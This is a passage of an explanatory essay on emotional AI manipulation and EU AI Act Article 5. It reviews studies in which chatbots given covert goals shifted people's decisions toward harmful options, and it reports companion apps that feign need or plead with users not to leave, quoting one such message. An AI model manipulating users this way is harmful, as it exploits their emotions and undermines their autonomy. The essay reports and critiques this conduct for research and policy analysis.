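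Interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) suggest what the pressure may be like in a longer relationship. Users described companions that claimed to need them and made their love depend on how much the user invested. One companion constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. When another woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. These accounts can't show how common such behaviour is or how much it changed anyone.

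Some evidence suggests that companions don't necessarily create lasting habits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are using court documents and simulated conversations to study how unhealthy attachments to chatbots develop. Their research might eventually reveal more about damage, which is hard to detect in a single conversation.

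#### Changing decisions

Keeping someone in a chat is easier than changing what they decide. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, assigned 233 people to a neutral chatbot or to one of two with a hidden harmful aim. Participants discussed invented problems about money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, 42.3% and 41.5% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option with the two manipulative chatbots, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. The effect was also large in the financial scenarios, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. They are 62.3% and 59.6% against 35.8% in the abstract, and 61.4% and 59.6% against 28.3% in the results section.

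This is stronger evidence for exploitation, because the influence was covert and most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Giving one of the chatbots a set of psychological tactics made little difference to people's decisions. Harmful shifts in the emotional scenarios became more common as people worked through them, which weakly suggests a cumulative effect, but the result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is far from showing that the chatbots damaged anyone's reasoning.

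*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, and in some conversations also told it to use manipulative techniques. The model generally influenced people more than the cards did on investments and policy, but the results on health were mixed.

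More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative cues when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while encouraging people to doubt their surroundings was associated with more. These are correlations, but they count against the idea that playing on emotions is always the strongest technique.

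Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason, which seems to cover both bypassing reason and damaging it. Their measurements don't distinguish between the two, or between manipulation and ordinary persuasion. They recorded what people believed and did straight after one text conversation, which involved no emotion profiling or companionship. Like the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the study shows that chatbots can influence people covertly, but it makes the case for lasting damage little stronger than it was in 2024.

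### When deception is acceptable

Six months after the article appeared, Bakir and McStay (2024) took a more permissive view, arguing that some deception by empathic AI is acceptable. They did so in *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?*, a white paper written to inform an engineering standard. A voice assistant that says "uh-huh" gives the false impression that someone is listening, but it makes conversation easier, and most users know that it has no feelings. People may also enjoy the illusion, as they do at the theatre.

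Bakir and McStay say the deception becomes manipulation when a system tailors its responses to someone's emotions in a way that undermines their autonomy. How serious this is depends partly on whether it causes harm or distress, whether the deception is obvious and whether anyone has explained it. Pleasure or convenience can count in its favour, but not if it reduces the user's freedom to decide. Bakir and McStay also expect more of a system that people treat as a loyal friend than of one treated like a shop assistant, and they urge particular care with children and lonely people.

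Bakir and McStay recommend honesty and safeguards on human-like design. An honest system would give accurate information about itself and would not feign mental states. Human-like features would have to avoid misleading people or affecting their autonomy or dignity. Bakir and McStay allow honesty to be balanced against a better experience for the user, as long as there are no real-world consequences or risk of confusion. The neutral farewell in the companion experiment, in which the chatbot said it hoped the user would have "a calm and peaceful day", would therefore probably be acceptable, though a strict honesty rule would prohibit it. The message "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave" would be unacceptable because it feigns a need in order to stop someone from leaving.

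## From the draft AI Act to the bans in force

The EU AI Act was still a draft when Bakir and colleagues wrote their article, and its ban on manipulation had already changed once. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the first version in 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that this version required intent, because it banned only systems that used their techniques "in order to" distort behaviour. A company whose software had learned from sales figures to offer skin cream to unhappy teenagers at midnight could have argued that it had not intended this.

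In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove that defence. Bakir and colleagues explain that its amendments extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour, whether or not the company that makes or uses them intends it. Parliament also expanded the Act's high-risk list to include systems that recognise emotions from the body and systems meant to influence voters. Companies may sell high-risk systems, but they must manage the risks, maintain data quality and make human oversight possible.

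In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argued that the amended draft was too vague. For example, Parliament had mentioned "personality traits" six times without defining them. Bakir and colleagues cite a shorter version of this argument, *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*.

Their more serious objection was that the ban applied only to distorted behaviour. A recommender system that learns people's preferences also changes them, because it alters what people see. The harm may come much later, when people act on their new preferences, and by then a regulator might struggle to connect it with the system. Franklin and colleagues therefore wanted the ban to cover preferences as well. Cohen (2023) made a related objection that the Commission's proposal relied on the idea of vulnerable groups, while machine learning can find the weak points in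 one individual's decision-making even if no group shares them.

### What Article 5 bans

The Act became law in 2024, and its bans, which Article 5 lists, have applied since 2 February 2025. The ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions, and a practice must meet all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
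3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b), doesn't depend on a particular technique. Instead, the system must exploit a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The requirements of distorted behaviour and significant harm remain, but there is no test about informed decisions. (The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, lists the same conditions for both bans, apparently through a copying error.)

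Parliament's version of Article 5(1)(b) would also have protected people whose "known or predicted personality traits" made them vulnerable. The final text drops the phrase, which avoids the problem of defining it but removes a protection. Anxiety alone would not now qualify Joanne's acquaintance, the "bag of nerves" who kept passing on conspiracy material, for protection.

A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

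The Act leaves most of its key terms undefined. The European Commission published its interpretation in February 2025 in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). But they do clarify some of the terms criticised as vague. For instance, an informed decision includes understanding how the system might affect one's behaviour, and impairing the ability to decide can include interfering with how people form opinions and beliefs. However, a change in beliefs or preferences isn't enough unless it leads to harmful behaviour, so the gap that worried Franklin and colleagues remains.

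The Commission also departs from the older accounts of manipulation by Susser and colleagues and by Sunstein, which require the manipulator to act deliberately. It says a system that learns manipulative techniques in training can break the ban, even if no human wanted it to. It exempts incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The Act is closer to Sunstein on disclosure, since the ban can protect people who know that someone is trying to influence them but cannot resist. A label telling a miserable teenager why she is seeing an advert would therefore not be enough to make the advert lawful, although the Commission treats openness as a sign of lawful persuasion. A regulator can also act before the manipulation succeeds if serious harm is reasonably likely.

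### Emotions in faces and emotions in posts

Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger, for example, but not its customers'. Of the seven settings in the focus groups, the ban would probably affect only the software that coaches sales staff, and only if the software judged the staff's own emotions.

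The European Commission interprets this ban as covering only systems that work from biometric data. That limit comes from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system and doesn't appear in the wording of the ban itself. The ban therefore covers a program that judges someone's mood from how they type, but not one that judges it from the words they write. It also doesn't affect a car sensor that warns a sleepy driver, because tiredness doesn't count as an emotion.

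Outside work and education, the Act classes biometric emotion recognition as high-risk and also sets transparency requirements for it. The Facebook feed in the study infers feelings from posts and clicks rather than biometric data, so these rules don't cover it. The bans on manipulation and exploitation can still apply, because they don't depend on the kind of data a system uses.

### Five cases

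The table applies both bans to cases like those in the study. The Commission discusses the toy that sets risky challenges, the timed advert and the companion. The other two cases are stories from the focus groups, and their answers extend the Commission's reasoning.

| Case | Banned technique or listed vulnerability? | Distorted behaviour? | Significant harm? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
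| Toy that sets a child risky challenges | Yes, the child's age | Yes | Yes, physical injury | Banned under (1)(b) |
| Toy that sells to anxious parents | Possibly a manipulative technique, but worry is not a listed vulnerability | Possibly | Rarely | Probably allowed |
| Advert timed by hidden emotion recognition | Yes, a manipulative technique, and also age if the target is a child | Probably | Not from one ordinary purchase | Banned only if the harm is serious |
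| Feed that spreads conspiracy content | Doubtful | Possibly, but hard to trace to the feed | Possibly | Probably allowed |
| Companion that breeds dependence | Yes, if it uses emotional pressure | Yes | Only in severe cases | Banned in severe cases |

A toy that encourages a child to climb furniture or handle sharp objects in return for digital rewards and praise is easy to fit into the Act, but nobody quoted from the focus groups described anything like this. Bina's worry, that a toy might steer a child away from the parents' values, is harder to fit. The Commission recognises that exploitative services can shape children's values and beliefs, but Bina would still have to show that this was likely to cause the child, or someone else, significant harm.

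The wording of Article 5(1)(b) makes it hard to apply to Ron's suspicion about the dinosaur. The ban applies only if the system distorts the behaviour of the vulnerable person or of someone in the same vulnerable group. Ron's toy exploits a child's difficulty with words, but the parent then buys something. Parents in extreme poverty might themselves count as vulnerable, but tired or worried ones do not.

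Article 5(1)(a) is more promising, since a toy that turns reports on a child's progress into sales pitches arguably uses a manipulative technique. Harm is harder to show, because an unnecessary reading kit is a small loss. The toy's maker could not be fined under this ban just for selling thousands of kits, because the Commission considers the scale of a harm but also expects the effect on each individual to be significant.

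The timed advert shows most clearly how much that threshold matters. The Commission describes a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. It calls this manipulation, as Susser and colleagues would. But Article 5 doesn't ban manipulation that isn't likely to cause significant harm, and one overpriced purchase presumably falls below that threshold.

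The sixteen-year-old who sees the skin cream advert has a better case than an adult would. Article 5(1)(b) covers her because of her age, and the Commission thinks that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. It lists anxiety, eating disorders and body dissatisfaction among the harms of addictive services. Months of adverts timed for when she feels worst could plausibly contribute to these, but a regulator would need evidence that they were likely to do so.

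The harm from conspiracy content can be serious enough, as it might have been when Alice's aunt refused a vaccine. But the Commission requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. Alice blamed what her aunt had read on Facebook, which doesn't show that the platform's ranking led her aunt to it. It is also unclear whether ranking other people's false posts counts as a deceptive technique. A regulator would have a stronger argument if it could show that the ranking system had learned to keep people scrolling by alarming them, and that the company knew and did nothing.

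According to the Commission, a companion app that imitates human emotion and makes its users dependent could fall under the ban if it is likely to lead to suicidal behaviour or similarly serious harm. An app that uses human-like design only to be more engaging, without causing unhealthy attachment or other serious harm, is lawful.

The pleading farewells in the companion-app experiments are a borderline case. A single one does no significant harm, but a year of them might. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up and may not be obvious at first. An adult user's loneliness would not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely, but Article 5(1)(a) might cover a companion app that exploits it.

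The law deals better with exploitation than with the other kind of manipulation in the study, damage to people's capacity for rational thought. Both bans address exploitation directly, though only where it threatens serious harm. The Act treats damage to rational thought mainly as a step towards a harmful decision. The Commission comes closest to treating it as a harm in itself when it discusses an addictive children's game, whose possible effects include poor concentration and reduced cognitive capacities. Article 5 would probably not protect an adult who gradually became worse at weighing evidence but never made a single disastrous decision.

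### The case for a narrow ban

There are good reasons not to ban everything that people might call manipulation. Most advertising appeals to feelings, and *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, protects common commercial practices that comply with the law. The Commission accepts persuasion that appeals to emotion as well as reason, provided the system's purpose is disclosed and people remain free to choose. The Commission also argues for interpreting the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. A company that could be fined 7% of its turnover needs to know in advance what is banned.

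Other EU laws add to the protection in Article 5. Consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive selling and doesn't require significant harm, so Ron's toy might break that law without breaking the AI Act. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using deceptive interface designs, and it makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks that their recommender systems create for society. That duty suits the conspiracy feed much better than a ban that requires a causal link to a particular harm. Political advertisers need people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online.

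According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the relationship between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's bans still needs clarification. Mark Leiser, a scholar whose work features in The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Consumers from the Dark*, argues that the AI Act is too vague and that some manipulative designs could escape it.

The narrow scope seems right for such a heavy penalty. But most of what the focus groups feared was fairly ordinary, such as a company making parents feel inadequate and then selling them something. The EU has left those cases largely to consumer and platform law. The Commission recommends precaution, as Bakir and colleagues did, but specifically for children, older people, disabled people and those in social or economic difficulty. Article 5 also does not adopt the researchers' suggestion to move platforms away from emotion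 profiling altogether. One of the Commission's examples of a harmless system is a music service that reads its users' emotions to choose songs, as long as it avoids playing them too many depressing ones.

### The position at the end of 2026

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. For emotional AI, much of the difficulty will be getting evidence, because a customer who sees an advert at a bad moment can't tell whether a system timed it that way.

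The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties are the main safeguards for emotion recognition that Article 5 doesn't ban. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026, but it wouldn't change the result in any of the five cases.

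British users can't rely on the AI Act when a company supplies a system only in the UK. The UK has left existing regulators to decide which uses of AI need attention. Bakir and colleagues urged Ofcom, the digital content regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to be highly alert to manipulation by emotional AI. The ICO had already warned in 2022 about inaccuracy, unfairness and discrimination in such systems.

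It had also noted that some emotional AI, such as a shop display that reacts to the mood of passers-by, may fall outside data protection law because it doesn't need to identify anyone. The EU's AI Act avoids this gap because its definition of biometric data doesn't require that the data can identify a particular person.

The ICO and Ofcom work with the UK's competition and financial regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In November 2026 the Emotional AI Lab drew attention to the forum's report on consumers and AI, which covers empathic AI and companions. The report suggests that the regulators now see the subject as their concern, but it doesn't create new legal duties.

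Companies can also follow IEEE 7014.1-2026, a voluntary standard from the engineering organisation IEEE that sets out ethical considerations for emulated empathy in general-purpose AI. McStay chaired the work on it, and other members of the Lab were in the working group. A voluntary standard can address conduct far below the AI Act's threshold of harm, such as an AI companion's pleas for its user to stay.

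Companies are free to ignore the standard, and those whose apps earn more from longer conversations have a reason to. The Commission's guidelines may give companies that sell in the EU some reason to follow it. The Commission recommends following industry standards as one way to prevent unintended harm, so a developer under investigation could cite its compliance as evidence that it had taken precautions.
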